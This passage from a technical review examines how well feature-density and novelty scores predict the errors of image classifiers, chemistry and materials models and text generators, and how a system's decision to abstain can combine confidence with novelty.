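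They then added 60 ambiguous digits to the pool for every clear one. Using feature density to choose which digits to label gave 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while using softmax entropy never gave more than about 50%, because it kept selecting ambiguous digits. These results show that low density can identify examples worth learning from, which is closer to what a safeguard is for than separating two datasets is.

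A user still has to decide how to combine the two measures. The implementation described in *probly* (2026) has no measure of total uncertainty. For selective prediction, where the predictor withholds its least reliable answers, it uses softmax entropy without the density.

### Choosing a layer

Postels and colleagues estimated both kinds of uncertainty from the features alone, without changing how the network is trained. At a chosen layer, they fitted a Gaussian mixture with five components to the features of each predicted class. They measured estimation uncertainty as the negative log density of a new input's features. To measure noise, they used Bayes' rule to turn the class densities into class probabilities, then computed the entropy of those probabilities.

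They found that the best layer depends on what is unfamiliar about the input. The table gives AUROC values for a ResNet at three layers and for an ensemble of ten networks.

| Training → unfamiliar images | Layer 1 | Layer 19 | Layer 34 | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.042 | 0.091 | 0.736 | 0.723 |
| CIFAR-10 → white noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.681 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 → the same images turned 90° | 0.553 | 0.543 | 0.757 | 0.824 |
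| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.991 | 0.934 | 0.907 | 0.976 |
| SVHN → the same images turned 90° | 0.615 | 0.689 | 0.918 | 0.957 |

At the first layer, house numbers get a much higher density than CIFAR-10 photographs, as they did with generative models of raw pixels. The deepest layer largely corrects this but is much worse at recognising white noise. That layer has only ten values per image, which leaves little room for anything beyond the differences between classes. Early layers respond to small patterns such as edges, which may be why they barely distinguish upright images from rotated ones.

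Postels and colleagues object to judging uncertainty estimates only by how well they detect foreign data. Estimation uncertainty should be high where the predictor generalises poorly, and a network may generalise well to some foreign inputs. They therefore gradually altered familiar images, rotating handwritten digits by up to 180° and adding increasing noise to pictures of house numbers, and tracked both accuracy and estimated uncertainty.

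Densities at early layers marked images as unfamiliar after small changes. At deep layers, the uncertainty estimates rose more gradually, much like those of ensembles. This suggests that deep features are better for tracking how well a predictor performs under moderate changes, although agreement with an ensemble doesn't show that either estimate is right for an individual input.

They also tried to reduce collapse by training the network to reconstruct its input as well as classify it. Giving reconstruction more weight made the detector better at detecting foreign datasets. It also made the detector flag slightly altered images more readily, although accuracy on those images fell in the same way as before. A developer who tunes such a setting to detect foreign data may therefore get more flags without any change in the errors. The same concern applies to spectral normalisation in Deep Deterministic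 Uncertainty, because the OOD benchmarks do not test whether the network's predictions are wrong on the extra inputs it flags.

### Whether feature distance answers the right question

Li and colleagues argue that small improvements cannot make these methods reliable. A feature-based score measures whether an input's features are far from those seen in training, whereas OOD detection is meant to determine whether the input came from a different distribution. They give two reasons why the results differ. The features may not contain the relevant difference, as with cats and dogs, or they may contain it among many irrelevant differences.

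To separate the two causes, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish familiar from foreign images using the features of four networks trained on ImageNet. Even with examples of the foreign images, which a real detector would lack, the classifier could not fully separate the two groups on difficult datasets. They call the remaining error irreducible.

That description is too strong, because other methods can do better than a linear classifier. In the two-class example, suppose foreign features are centred at $(0,0)$, with the same spread as each class. Every linear score has an AUROC of 0.5, since both groups are symmetric around the origin, but the Mahalanobis score reaches about 0.90. Linear classifiers are much more powerful with hundreds of features, so their result is still good evidence that some information is missing.

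Their evidence on irrelevant features is stronger. Selecting the most useful directions with foreign examples raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions selected for one foreign dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know what novel inputs will look like cannot select them in advance. The relative Mahalanobis score, which is meant to address this problem without foreign examples, gave little or no improvement for vision transformers, a newer type of image network.

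Larger networks and broader training data reduced both problems without removing them. This is consistent with the high scores that *Scaling Pretrained Representations* reports for large pretrained networks, because a network trained on many kinds of images is more likely to have features that separate cats from dogs. If that network is not the predictor, however, the detector no longer measures density in the features the predictor uses. It may flag a dog that the predictor treats as a cat, but it may also flag a change of style that does not affect the prediction.

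For a safeguard, the objection matters most when foreign inputs belong to new classes, and less when they have familiar labels. Li and colleagues tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They found that a confidence threshold set to accept 95% of familiar examples also accepted about 95% of examples from a second dataset, SNLI. They count this as a failure, but SNLI has the same task, with sentences from image captions, so the model may be right about many of its examples, and accepting those would be correct.

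Li and colleagues themselves say that many users should prefer a network that handles mild changes well over a detector that flags them. Network designers try to make predictions insensitive to changes such as a small shift of the image, so features that overlap after such a change are a sign that the design has worked.

### Features of language models

Ren and colleagues also tested their scores on BERT, an early language model, using a benchmark in which some requests fall outside the intents the system can recognise. With features from the pretrained model and no further training, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.755 and the relative score 0.920. After they trained the model to classify the known intents, the two scores rose to 0.979 and 0.976, only slightly better than the 0.970 obtained from the classifier's own confidence (its highest class probability). They suggest that this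 training removed features that did not help to separate the intents.

A model that generates text has no fixed set of classes, so there may be no labels for computing class means. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) instead fits a single Gaussian to a language model's internal activations on ordinary prompts, both harmless and harmful. It then uses the Mahalanobis distance to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around the model's safeguards.

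## How well novelty scores predict errors in practice

The AUROC values in the last two sections mostly measure how well a score separates one dataset from another. To test whether a score predicts errors, researchers need the correct answers for the test inputs. They have run such tests most often on image classifiers and on models of molecules and materials. In both fields, errors are usually larger or more frequent among novel inputs, but the trend is much clearer for groups of inputs than for individual predictions.

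### Which cases count as failures

A benchmark can measure how well a score flags inputs from another source (OOD detection) or how well it flags wrong predictions (failure detection). Which of two methods looks better can depend on which of these the benchmark measures.

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 familiar images, of which the classifier gets 100 wrong, and 1,000 unfamiliar ones. A perfect novelty detector flags exactly the unfamiliar images, while a perfect error detector flags exactly the wrong predictions. The table gives their AUROC values, with tied pairs counting as half.

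| Unfamiliar images | Positive cases | Perfect novelty detector | Perfect error detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightened photographs, 400 of them misclassified | All unfamiliar images | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Brightened photographs, 400 of them misclassified | All wrong predictions | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| New classes, all misclassified | All unfamiliar images | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| New classes, all misclassified | All wrong predictions | 0.95 | 1.00 |

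With brightened photographs, the OOD benchmark counts 600 correct predictions as failures and 100 wrong ones as successes, so a detector that finds every error scores only 0.65. The two benchmarks nearly agree on new classes, because the classifier cannot label those images correctly. They differ slightly because the classifier also makes mistakes on familiar images.

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) recommend testing every score against the classifier's actual failures. When testing on new classes, they also leave out misclassified images from familiar classes. Counting those images as successes would reward a score for missing them, and counting them as failures would mix the detection of ordinary mistakes into the result for new classes. Without them, both ideal detectors in the example score 1.00. Leaving them out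 is reasonable for studying new classes alone, but an operator also has to deal with ordinary mistakes.

Later work on safety monitors, such as *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), has adopted the same target. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies such monitors to aircraft landing, calls OOD detection a rough proxy for errors at best. It counts any prediction that is not acceptably accurate as a failure, and this definition also works for predictors that output numbers.

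### Image classifiers

Guérin and colleagues measured how much protection a perfect novelty detector would give. They trained two types of network on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and paired each dataset's ordinary test images with nine unfamiliar sets, which gave 54 combinations. Three of the unfamiliar sets contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks (small changes designed to make a network fail). Since they knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a detector that flagged exactly those.

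On inputs from new classes, the simulated detector missed more than 7% of the errors in at least half of the 18 combinations. On altered images and attacks, it missed a larger share and also rejected many correct predictions.

These shares depend on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. A CIFAR-10 classifier with the 93.7% accuracy mentioned earlier makes about 630 errors on 10,000 ordinary images. If we add 10,000 images of new classes, a perfect novelty detector catches 94% of all errors. If new classes make up only 1% of the inputs, it catches 14%, because most errors are then on familiar images. Benchmarks with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images therefore overstate the share of errors that novelty detection would catch in a system that rarely receives unfamiliar images.

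Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors. Two of them, the Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box, used the network's features. Outside-the-Box accepts an input if its features fall inside boxes drawn around those of the training data. The other four used the network's outputs, such as its highest class probability. The ranking depended on the task. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of wrong predictions, but it had no such clear lead in catching unfamiliar images.

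Outside-the-Box works slightly better if the detector is fitted without the training images that the network itself gets wrong. These images (127 of 50,000 for one ResNet) often have unusual features that enlarge the boxes. Leaving them out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, and the share of flags that fell on wrong predictions stayed at about 68%.

Jaeger and colleagues tested a wider range of shifts on six image datasets, including animal photographs from camera traps and medical tissue scans. The shifts included corrupted images, new classes, and unfamiliar kinds of a known class, such as an ape species that was absent from training but should still be labeled "ape". For a vision transformer, they compared the Mahalanobis distance in its features with the highest softmax probability.

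Their main measure is the error rate among the predictions that remain after filtering out the least trusted ones, averaged over all possible thresholds. If a score ranks predictions at random, this average equals the ordinary error rate. The table gives some of the results in per cent, and lower values are better.

| Test images | No filtering | Softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
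| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 8.4 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 23.0 | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-100, unfamiliar kinds of known classes | 20.1 | 7.0 | 15.8 |
| ImageNet photographs, unfamiliar kinds of known classes | 24.1 | 10.5 | 15.9 |
| Tissue scans, unfamiliar kinds of known classes | 16.6 | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as new classes | 54.8 | 23.8 | 21.9 |
| SVHN, with some digits as new classes | 42.6 | 14.7 | 12.4 |

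The Mahalanobis distance does slightly better with new classes and worse in every other row. It does worst on unfamiliar kinds of known classes in CIFAR-100, where it ranks a random wrong prediction above a random right one 58% of the time, compared with 82% for the softmax probability. The classifier had never seen these kinds of object but still labelled 80% of the images correctly.

Which score predicts errors best can also depend on how precisely the computer stores numbers. Confident classifiers produce many probabilities so close to 1 that the computer rounds them to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the softmax probability had an AUROC for failures of 0.949 with 64-bit numbers and 0.859 with the usual 32-bit ones. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.904, so it would have appeared to be the better score if Jaeger and colleagues had used 32-bit numbers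 instead of 64-bit ones.

Their experiments date from 2022 and include only one score based on distance in feature space. The improvements Müller and Hein reported in 2025 were in detecting foreign images, so they do not show whether newer distance scores have caught up with softmax probabilities at finding errors in known classes.

### Applicability domains in chemistry

Chemists call the range of inputs on which they can trust a model its applicability domain. *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing molecules, calls predictions "trustworthy only for molecules resembling its training data" and offers 11 checks for this resemblance, including nearest-neighbour distance, convex hulls and leverage. For a linear model with a negligible prior, leverage is the weight uncertainty divided by the noise variance, so it reflects uncertainty in the model's weights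 as well as how unusual the input is.

Early and influential evidence comes from models that predict a molecule's biological activity from its structure. Sheridan, Feuston and colleagues (2004), in *Similarity to Molecules in the Training Set Is a Good Discriminator*, held out molecules from 20 sets of activity data and looked for measures that could predict the typical size of the error. The two useful measures were the new molecule's similarity to the nearest training molecule and the number of close neighbours it had in the training set. These are closely related to nearest-neighbour distance and local density.

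Current models show the same trend. *ToxLens* (2026) predicts several kinds of toxicity and divides its test molecules into four groups by their Tanimoto similarity to the nearest training molecule. Tanimoto similarity is the number of structural features two molecules share, divided by the number found in at least one of them. The predictor's average AUROC, which measures how well it separates toxic molecules from harmless ones, rises from 0.77 in the least similar group to 0.86 in the most similar. The calibration error, the typical gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, falls from 0.13 to 0.08.

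The strength of the trend varies between kinds of toxicity. In a test of binding to the oestrogen receptor, the four groups score 0.71, 0.81, 0.95 and 0.96. In the Ames test, which looks for chemicals that cause mutations, the scores differ only modestly. For several other kinds of toxicity, accuracy does not rise steadily with similarity, partly because some groups contain few toxic molecules. *ToxLens* therefore warns against using similarity as a fixed rule for individual molecules. Even the least similar group averages 0.77, well above chance, so discarding that quarter of the molecules would lose many useful predictions.

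*Improving the accuracy and generalizability of molecular property regression models* (2025) reports prediction errors for lipophilicity, a numerical measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water. The root-mean-square error was 0.514 on validation molecules and 0.843 on a test set chosen to include structurally less similar ones.

Such comparisons can exaggerate the effect of novelty, because unfamiliar molecules may be inherently harder to predict. *QT-Net* (2026) examines this by withholding certain atomic environments (an atom together with its surroundings) from training. Molecules containing those environments were harder to predict even for models trained on them. To control for this, the study compares the errors of two models on the same molecules, when only one of the models was trained on the environment.

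*QT-Net* finds that error rises with distance from the training set in every model configuration. With 160 training molecules, error is 1.3 to 1.4 times as large for molecules with at least three rare atoms as for molecules with none. With the full training set, the ratio is 1.8 to 1.9, and it reaches 4.2 on another test set. More data therefore reduced error proportionally more for molecules without rare atoms.

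### From group averages to individual errors

In *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how well density predicts individual errors and average errors within groups, using four materials datasets and one synthetic dataset. The materials models predicted how easily impurities move through metals, how strong steels are, how radiation makes steel brittle, and the temperature at which materials become superconducting. For each dataset, they trained four types of model: a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and ensembles of neural networks, support vector machines and linear models.

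They fitted a kernel density estimate to the training features and turned it into a score between 0 and 1:

$$d(x)=1-\frac{\hat p(x)}{\max_i \hat p(x_i)},$$

where the maximum is over the training inputs $x_i$. The score is 0 where the training data are densest and 1 where the estimated density is zero. Their kernel is exactly zero beyond a certain distance, so every input far from the training data scores 1. The score therefore cannot rank a moderately unfamiliar material against an extremely unfamiliar one.

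To obtain unfamiliar test materials, they sorted each dataset into clusters and left out one cluster at a time. They also used ordinary random splits. They applied a lenient standard, counting a prediction as acceptable if its error was smaller than the typical error from always predicting the average outcome.

They then used the area under the precision–recall curve to measure how well density identified acceptable predictions. Precision is the share of accepted predictions that are acceptable, and recall is the share of acceptable predictions that the detector accepts. An uninformative score has an area equal to the overall share of acceptable cases, which is the baseline in the table. They assessed predictions first one at a time and then in ten groups of inputs with similar density, comparing each group's root-mean-square error with that of the constant guess. The results are for random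 forests.

| Dataset | Individual predictions: baseline | Individual predictions: density | Groups: baseline | Groups: density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impurities in metals | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Radiation and brittleness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Synthetic data | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Steel strength | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Superconductors | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.78 |

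Density beats the baseline every time, as it does for the other three types of predictor. For groups it is often perfect, which Schultz and colleagues attribute partly to the way they formed the groups. Choosing the best threshold can also overfit when there are only about ten groups to separate. The results for individual predictions are less impressive but more relevant to an operator who has to decide about one input.

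Much of the difference comes from averaging. Suppose errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and their standard deviation is $r$ times larger for novel inputs than for familiar ones. The chance that a random novel input has a larger error than a random familiar one is

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan r.$$

This probability is 65% when $r=1.64$ (the ratio between the two lipophilicity errors above), 58% when $r=1.3$, and 85% when $r=4.2$. But the root-mean-square error of 100 novel inputs exceeds that of 100 familiar ones more than 99% of the time, even when $r=1.3$. So a score can show a nearly perfect trend across groups while doing little better than chance on single inputs.

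Schultz and colleagues consider this limit unavoidable, because an unreliable predictor is sometimes right by chance. The limit applies to any score that estimates only the typical size of an error, including novelty scores. A score that uses more information about the input could still do better, as the softmax probability does for images.

Their summary measure can also make density look more useful than it is. They chose each threshold to maximise F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and report values above 0.7 for individual predictions in 18 of 20 combinations of dataset and predictor. In seven of the 20, however, recall is 1.00 and precision equals the baseline, which is the result of accepting every prediction. The random forest for superconductors, one of these seven, has an F1 of 0.77 because 62% of its predictions are acceptable, although the detector rejects essentially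 none of them. The areas in the table are better evidence that density is informative.

Density could separate poor predictions from adequate ones, but it could not reliably identify the excellent ones. On the synthetic data, 93% of the random forest's accepted predictions met the original standard of accuracy. When Schultz and colleagues reduced the allowed error to a quarter of the original, they had to lower the threshold from 1.00 to 0.74, and recall fell from 0.86 to 0.73. When they reduced it to a hundredth of the original, only 19% of the accepted predictions met the standard.

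They also shuffled the outcomes so that the inputs contained no information about them. The predictor then failed at every density, and no density threshold could separate good predictions from bad. In another test, they increased the number of features in the metals data from 25 to as many as 1,000. Density worked best with 25 or 50 features, where F1 was about 0.09 higher than with the larger sets.

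Density was less consistent at indicating how good the predictors' error bars were. It perfectly separated groups with accurate error bars from those with inaccurate ones in nine of the 20 combinations, but did worse than the baseline in two.

Others now use the method routinely. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) sets density thresholds for models of 33 properties, so that each new prediction is labeled by whether the material is inside the domain. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) applies the method to the work function, the energy needed to remove an electron from a surface. Predictions there also became less accurate, and error bars less reliable, as density fell.

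### Unfamiliar chemistry that models predict well

Researchers often create an unfamiliar test set by a simple rule, such as leaving every material that contains a certain element out of the training data. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) built more than 700 such tests from three databases, the largest with about a million entries. Each test left out one element, one period or group of the periodic table, or one type of crystal symmetry. They trained several kinds of model on the rest and checked the predictions for the materials left out.

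They mainly analyzed predictions of formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. They measured accuracy by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions only as accurate as always guessing the test group's average. Using a database of 146,000 materials, they left one element at a time out of training. A graph neural network called ALIGNN scored above 0.95 for 85% of the elements, and XGBoost, a simpler method based on decision trees, for 68%. When they left out one crystal symmetry group at a time, ALIGNN scored above 0.95 in every test.

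These results are less surprising given that the models represent each element by properties such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table. The training data contained no bonds between the missing element and any other, but on those scales a missing element often lies between elements that were in the data. A language model that took text descriptions of the crystals as input did worst in most of the tests with missing elements, possibly because the descriptions did not show which elements were similar.

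Even a small training set could be enough to make accurate predictions for compounds of a metal it doesn't contain. Li, Rubungo and colleagues restricted one database to compounds of six neighbouring metals, from chromium to copper, which left about 1,200 structures. When they held out each metal in turn, $R^2$ ranged from 0.87 to 0.93, compared with 0.93 for a random split.

In the models' representations of materials, most test sets lay in regions with plenty of training data. The test sets with poor results contained mainly materials outside those regions. For whole groups of materials, distance from the training data in a suitable representation therefore predicted error better than the rule used to define the groups as unfamiliar. In the poor cases, more training data or longer training barely helped and sometimes made the predictions worse, and a larger database adds little if it still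 has no materials near the test materials.

The poor cases were mostly nonmetals such as hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. For hydrogen and fluorine, $R^2$ was negative, so predicting the group's average would have been more accurate. Many of these errors were systematic. ALIGNN overestimated the formation energy of oxygen compounds, but its predictions still had a correlation of 0.9 with the true values. A researcher could therefore use the predictions to rank oxides by stability, but would need to correct them before using the energies themselves. Density alone does not show which of these uses a prediction is good enough for.

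### Summaries and translations

Text generation rarely has a single right answer, so researchers have to rate the quality of each output. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) studied one model trained to summarise BBC news articles and another trained to translate English into French. They tested the summariser on articles from other publishers and on informal texts such as online dialogues. They tested the translator on sources including legal and medical texts, software documents and Reddit comments.

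Their novelty score is the relative Mahalanobis distance, computed from features averaged over all the words in the input or output. They used ordinary web text for the background distribution. They compared the score with perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the words it writes.

Perplexity was a poor sign of novelty. It was lower for CNN and Daily Mail articles than for BBC articles, and its AUROC was 0.424, compared with 0.958 for distance in the output features. A common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted".

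Ren, Luo and colleagues also tested whether these scores could be used to pick out the better outputs, using human ratings for the summaries. Perplexity, which reflects the model's confidence in its own words, was a reasonable guide to quality when the inputs resembled the training data but unreliable when they did not. On shifted inputs, combining it with the novelty score worked much better than using perplexity alone.

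The score that best separated the datasets was not necessarily the best for judging quality. A classifier trained to tell BBC articles from web text had an AUROC of 0.997 on CNN and Daily Mail inputs, compared with 0.828 for the relative distance. But the classifier gave similar scores to news from other publishers and to informal dialogues, whereas the relative distance scored the news between the BBC articles and the dialogues. Ren, Luo and colleagues suggest that the relative distance may be better for deciding which outputs to keep, since a summariser trained on one news source can still be useful for another.

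In machine translation, labeling texts as out-of-distribution (OOD) because they come from a new source can be misleading, as it was for legal texts. The relative distance of the input had an AUROC of only 0.389 for them, so it tended to rank them as more familiar than the ordinary test sentences. They also shared more individual words with the training data than any other test set did. An OOD benchmark counts the low AUROC as a failure to detect a new source, but accepting the texts would be right if the translations were good.

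These models are several years old, and each was trained for one task on a limited dataset. Their results may not carry over to current general-purpose language models, whose training data cover many more kinds of text.

### Why the results differ between fields

Novelty scores look more useful in chemistry than in image classification partly because researchers have compared them with different baselines. Schultz and colleagues compared density with a baseline that has no information about the input. Jaeger and colleagues compared the Mahalanobis distance with softmax probabilities, which already predict errors well. If they had compared the distance only with chance, it would have looked useful in every test, because its AUROC for detecting failures ranged from 0.58 to 0.99.

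The spread of predictions within each ensemble that Schultz and colleagues trained measures the predictor's own uncertainty, and could be used instead of density to predict errors. In their main comparison, they use this spread to construct error bars. Their results show that density is informative about the errors of materials models, but the comparison does not test whether density identifies individual errors better than the spread does.

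Materials models and image networks also use different features. Materials scientists often select a few dozen features known to affect the outcome, so a material with unusual values for them differs in ways that matter to the prediction. An image network has hundreds of learned features, and an unfamiliar species or style can change many of them without changing the correct label. Schultz and colleagues' results got worse with more features, which suggests that chemistry would lose some of its advantage if researchers selected the features for measuring density less carefully.

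How closely error follows novelty also depends on whether the model predicts a number or a class. The error in a numerical prediction can grow gradually as molecules become less familiar, so average error rises smoothly. A classifier's answer stays right until another class scores higher than the correct one, so a large change in the input may have no effect, while a small change near a class boundary can make the answer wrong. Error follows novelty more closely when inputs belong to new classes, and this is where novelty scores perform best relative to confidence scores.

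Developers can measure how novelty scores relate to their own predictor's errors by holding out whole clusters of labelled data, as Schultz and colleagues did. This requires examples of failure, which novelty detection otherwise does not need, and it covers only the kinds of novelty that the held-out clusters represent.

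## Deciding what to do with a flagged input

To decide whether to withhold predictions for flagged inputs, an operator needs to know how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer, as well as whether those predictions are wrong more often than others.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong prediction costs 1, a right one costs nothing, and abstaining costs $c$. The expected cost of answering is then the probability of error, so abstaining is cheaper when

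$$P(\text{error}\mid x)>c.$$

Under Chow's rule, a system should abstain whenever the chance of error is above $c$, where $c$ is how bad no answer is relative to a wrong answer. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as no answer, then $c=0.1$ and the system should abstain whenever the chance of error is above 10%.

Suppose a detector flags 100 of every 1,000 inputs, and the predictor is wrong on 12% of the flagged inputs and 4% of the others. It then makes 12 errors on the flagged inputs and 36 on the other 900. The table gives the total cost per 1,000 inputs.

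| Cost of abstaining, $c$ | Answer everything | Reject flagged inputs | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 48 | 38 | 20 |
| 0.08 | 48 | 44 | 80 |
| 0.20 | 48 | 56 | 200 |

Rejecting the flagged inputs lowers the cost only if $c$ is below 0.12, and rejecting everything is best if $c$ is below 0.04. The flag affects the best decision only when $c$ lies between these two error rates. The saving is largest at $c=0.048$, where using the flag lowers the cost from 48 to 40.8, or by 15%. A flag can therefore be of little or no use even when the error rate is three times as high among flagged inputs as among the rest.

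The 12% is an average over the 100 flagged inputs, and Chow's rule should use everything known about each one. If the predictor is wrong on 42% of 25 inputs and 2% of the other 75, the average is still 12%. An operator who can tell the two groups apart should reject the 25 even at $c=0.2$, although a 12% error rate is too low to justify rejecting all 100.

The expected loss from abstaining can also vary between inputs. Suppose a radiologist reviews each rejected scan, and she errs on 4% of ordinary scans but 10% of unusual ones. Counting each error as a loss of 1 and each review as a loss of 0.03, abstaining has an expected loss of 0.07 on an ordinary scan and 0.13 on an unusual one. With the error rates above, keeping the predictor's answer would have a lower expected loss even on the flagged scans, because they are difficult for her too.

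### Why one score rarely serves both purposes

A classifier should abstain both on familiar inputs that it is likely to get wrong and on inputs from classes it has no label for. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) shows that a score can get better at detecting inputs from unknown classes by getting worse at detecting likely errors on familiar inputs.

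For example, suppose a classifier is right on 80% of familiar inputs. One score ranks a random foreign input as more novel than a correctly classified familiar one 90% of the time, but as more novel than a misclassified familiar one only 40% of the time. Its AUROC for OOD detection is $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.4=0.80$. A second score that raises the 40% to 80% and changes nothing else has an AUROC of 0.88. Its AUROC is higher because it ranks the classifier's mistakes as more familiar, but an operator wants to reject those mistakes too.

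Xia and Bouganis tested a ResNet trained on 200 ImageNet classes, using photographs of plants from iNaturalist as foreign images. They compared the highest softmax probability with the energy score, which uses the classifier's raw outputs before they are converted to probabilities. The energy score was better at separating foreign images from familiar ones (out-of-distribution, or OOD, detection). However, it was much worse at separating right from wrong predictions on familiar images, and no better at separating foreign images from correctly classified ones.

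Thresholding a classifier's highest softmax probability can fail to detect inputs from unknown classes. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, consider a case where all the known classes are equally likely at every input. With two known classes, the highest probability is always 0.5, whether the chance that the input belongs to an unknown class is 10% or 90%, so no threshold on that probability can separate the two cases.

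### A rule that combines confidence and novelty

Narasimhan and colleagues derive the best rule for a mixture of familiar and foreign inputs. Let $e(x)$ be the chance of error if $x$ is familiar, $p(x)$ the density of familiar inputs and $q(x)$ the density of foreign ones. The system should abstain when

$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\,e(x)+c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}>c_{\text{in}},$$

where $c_{\text{in}}$ is the penalty for rejecting familiar inputs and $c_{\text{out}}$ the penalty for accepting foreign ones. The constants also absorb the share of foreign inputs. With $c_{\text{out}}=0$, this reduces to Chow's rule for familiar inputs. With $c_{\text{in}}+c_{\text{out}}=1$, the term $e(x)$ disappears and the rule becomes the density-ratio test from the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

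If every answer to a foreign input is wrong and all errors cost the same, the combined rule amounts to applying Chow's rule to the total probability of error:

$$P(\text{error}\mid x)=P(\text{foreign}\mid x)+P(\text{familiar}\mid x)\,e(x).$$

The earlier classifier separates two classes centred at −1 and +1. Suppose 5% of its inputs are foreign, centred at 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and abstaining incurs a loss of 0.1.

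| Input | Density of familiar inputs | Chance of error if familiar | Chance that it is foreign | Total chance of error | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.242 | 50% | 0% | 50% | Abstain |
| 2 | 0.123 | 1.8% | 0.2% | 2.0% | Answer |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.03% | 85% | 85% | Abstain |
| −4 | 0.002 | 0.03% | 0% | 0.03% | Answer |

A rule based only on the classifier's confidence would answer at 4. A density threshold would answer at 0, and it would have to treat 4 and −4 the same because their densities are equal. The combined rule gets all four right, but only because we specified where foreign inputs fall and how common they are. If we assume instead that they are spread evenly between −10 and 10, the chance of error at −4 becomes 54% and the system abstains there too. If we keep them centred at 5 but make them one in 1,000, the chance of error at 4 drops to just under 10%, and the system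 answers.

The rule also assumes that answers to foreign inputs are wrong. Xia and Bouganis ensure this by counting only inputs from classes outside the training labels as OOD. If the classifier were right on 60% of foreign inputs, as it might be when only the style of a photograph has changed, the chance of error at 4 would be 34%. Xia and Bouganis acknowledge that a developer can choose how heavily to weigh each kind of error but cannot control the share of foreign inputs and probably knows little about it.

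### Estimating the combined rule

Xia and Bouganis avoid estimating $q(x)$. Their method, SIRC (Softmax Information Retaining Combination), starts from a confidence score $S_1$, such as the highest softmax probability. It adjusts this with a second score $S_2$, such as the total size of the network's features, which they expect to be lower for foreign inputs:

$$C=-\big(S_1^{\max}-S_1\big)\big(1+e^{-b(S_2-a)}\big).$$

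The system rejects inputs with low $C$. The constant $a$ is three standard deviations below the mean of $S_2$ on familiar data, and $b$ is one divided by that standard deviation. An input with a softmax probability of 0.95 and an average $S_2$ gets $C=-0.05$. If its $S_2$ is six standard deviations below average, $C$ falls to −1.05, well below the −0.42 of an input with a probability of 0.6 and an average $S_2$.

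The formula multiplies the two parts, so it can't reject a very confident prediction on novelty alone. At a probability of 0.9999, the same strange input gets $C=-0.002$ and ranks as more trustworthy than the ordinary one at 0.95. Narasimhan and colleagues point out that the optimal rule adds the two parts instead, so a high enough density ratio is sufficient to reject an input.

They propose two ways to estimate the additive rule. The first uses only familiar data and replaces the density ratio with an existing novelty score. Its guarantee depends on how closely that score approximates the ratio, which cannot be checked with familiar data alone. The second also uses unlabelled inputs from deployment. As in Scott and Blanchard's method, it trains a classifier to separate these inputs from the training data and uses the classifier to estimate the ratio $(1-\pi)+\pi\,q(x)/p(x)$, where $\pi$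 is the share of foreign inputs.

The ratio equals $1-\pi$ at inputs known never to occur among the foreign ones, because $q(x)=0$ there. If it averages 0.9 on such inputs and is 1.64 at a new one, then $\pi=0.1$ and the density ratio at the new input is $(1.64-0.9)/0.1=7.4$.

Narasimhan and colleagues suggest using a random subset of the training data as these certain cases, and their experiments use familiar images this way. This works only if foreign inputs never resemble familiar ones. If the two distributions overlap everywhere, the ratio averages exactly 1 over the training distribution, whatever the value of $\pi$. The method would then estimate that nothing in the stream is foreign, and would divide by zero.

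The next table compares methods that use only familiar data by the average penalty for accepted predictions across different rates of abstention (lower is better). Half of the test images are foreign, and accepting one of them carries three times the penalty of an error on a familiar image. The "residual" is the part of an image's features outside the directions that familiar images mainly occupy.

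| Training → foreign images | Softmax probability | SIRC with residual | Additive rule with residual | Additive rule with feature size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → SVHN | 0.318 | 0.270 | 0.204 | 0.223 |
| CIFAR-100 → Textures | 0.350 | 0.355 | 0.461 | 0.241 |
| ImageNet → CelebA | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.145 | 0.337 |
| ImageNet → ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.327 | 0.378 | 0.333 |

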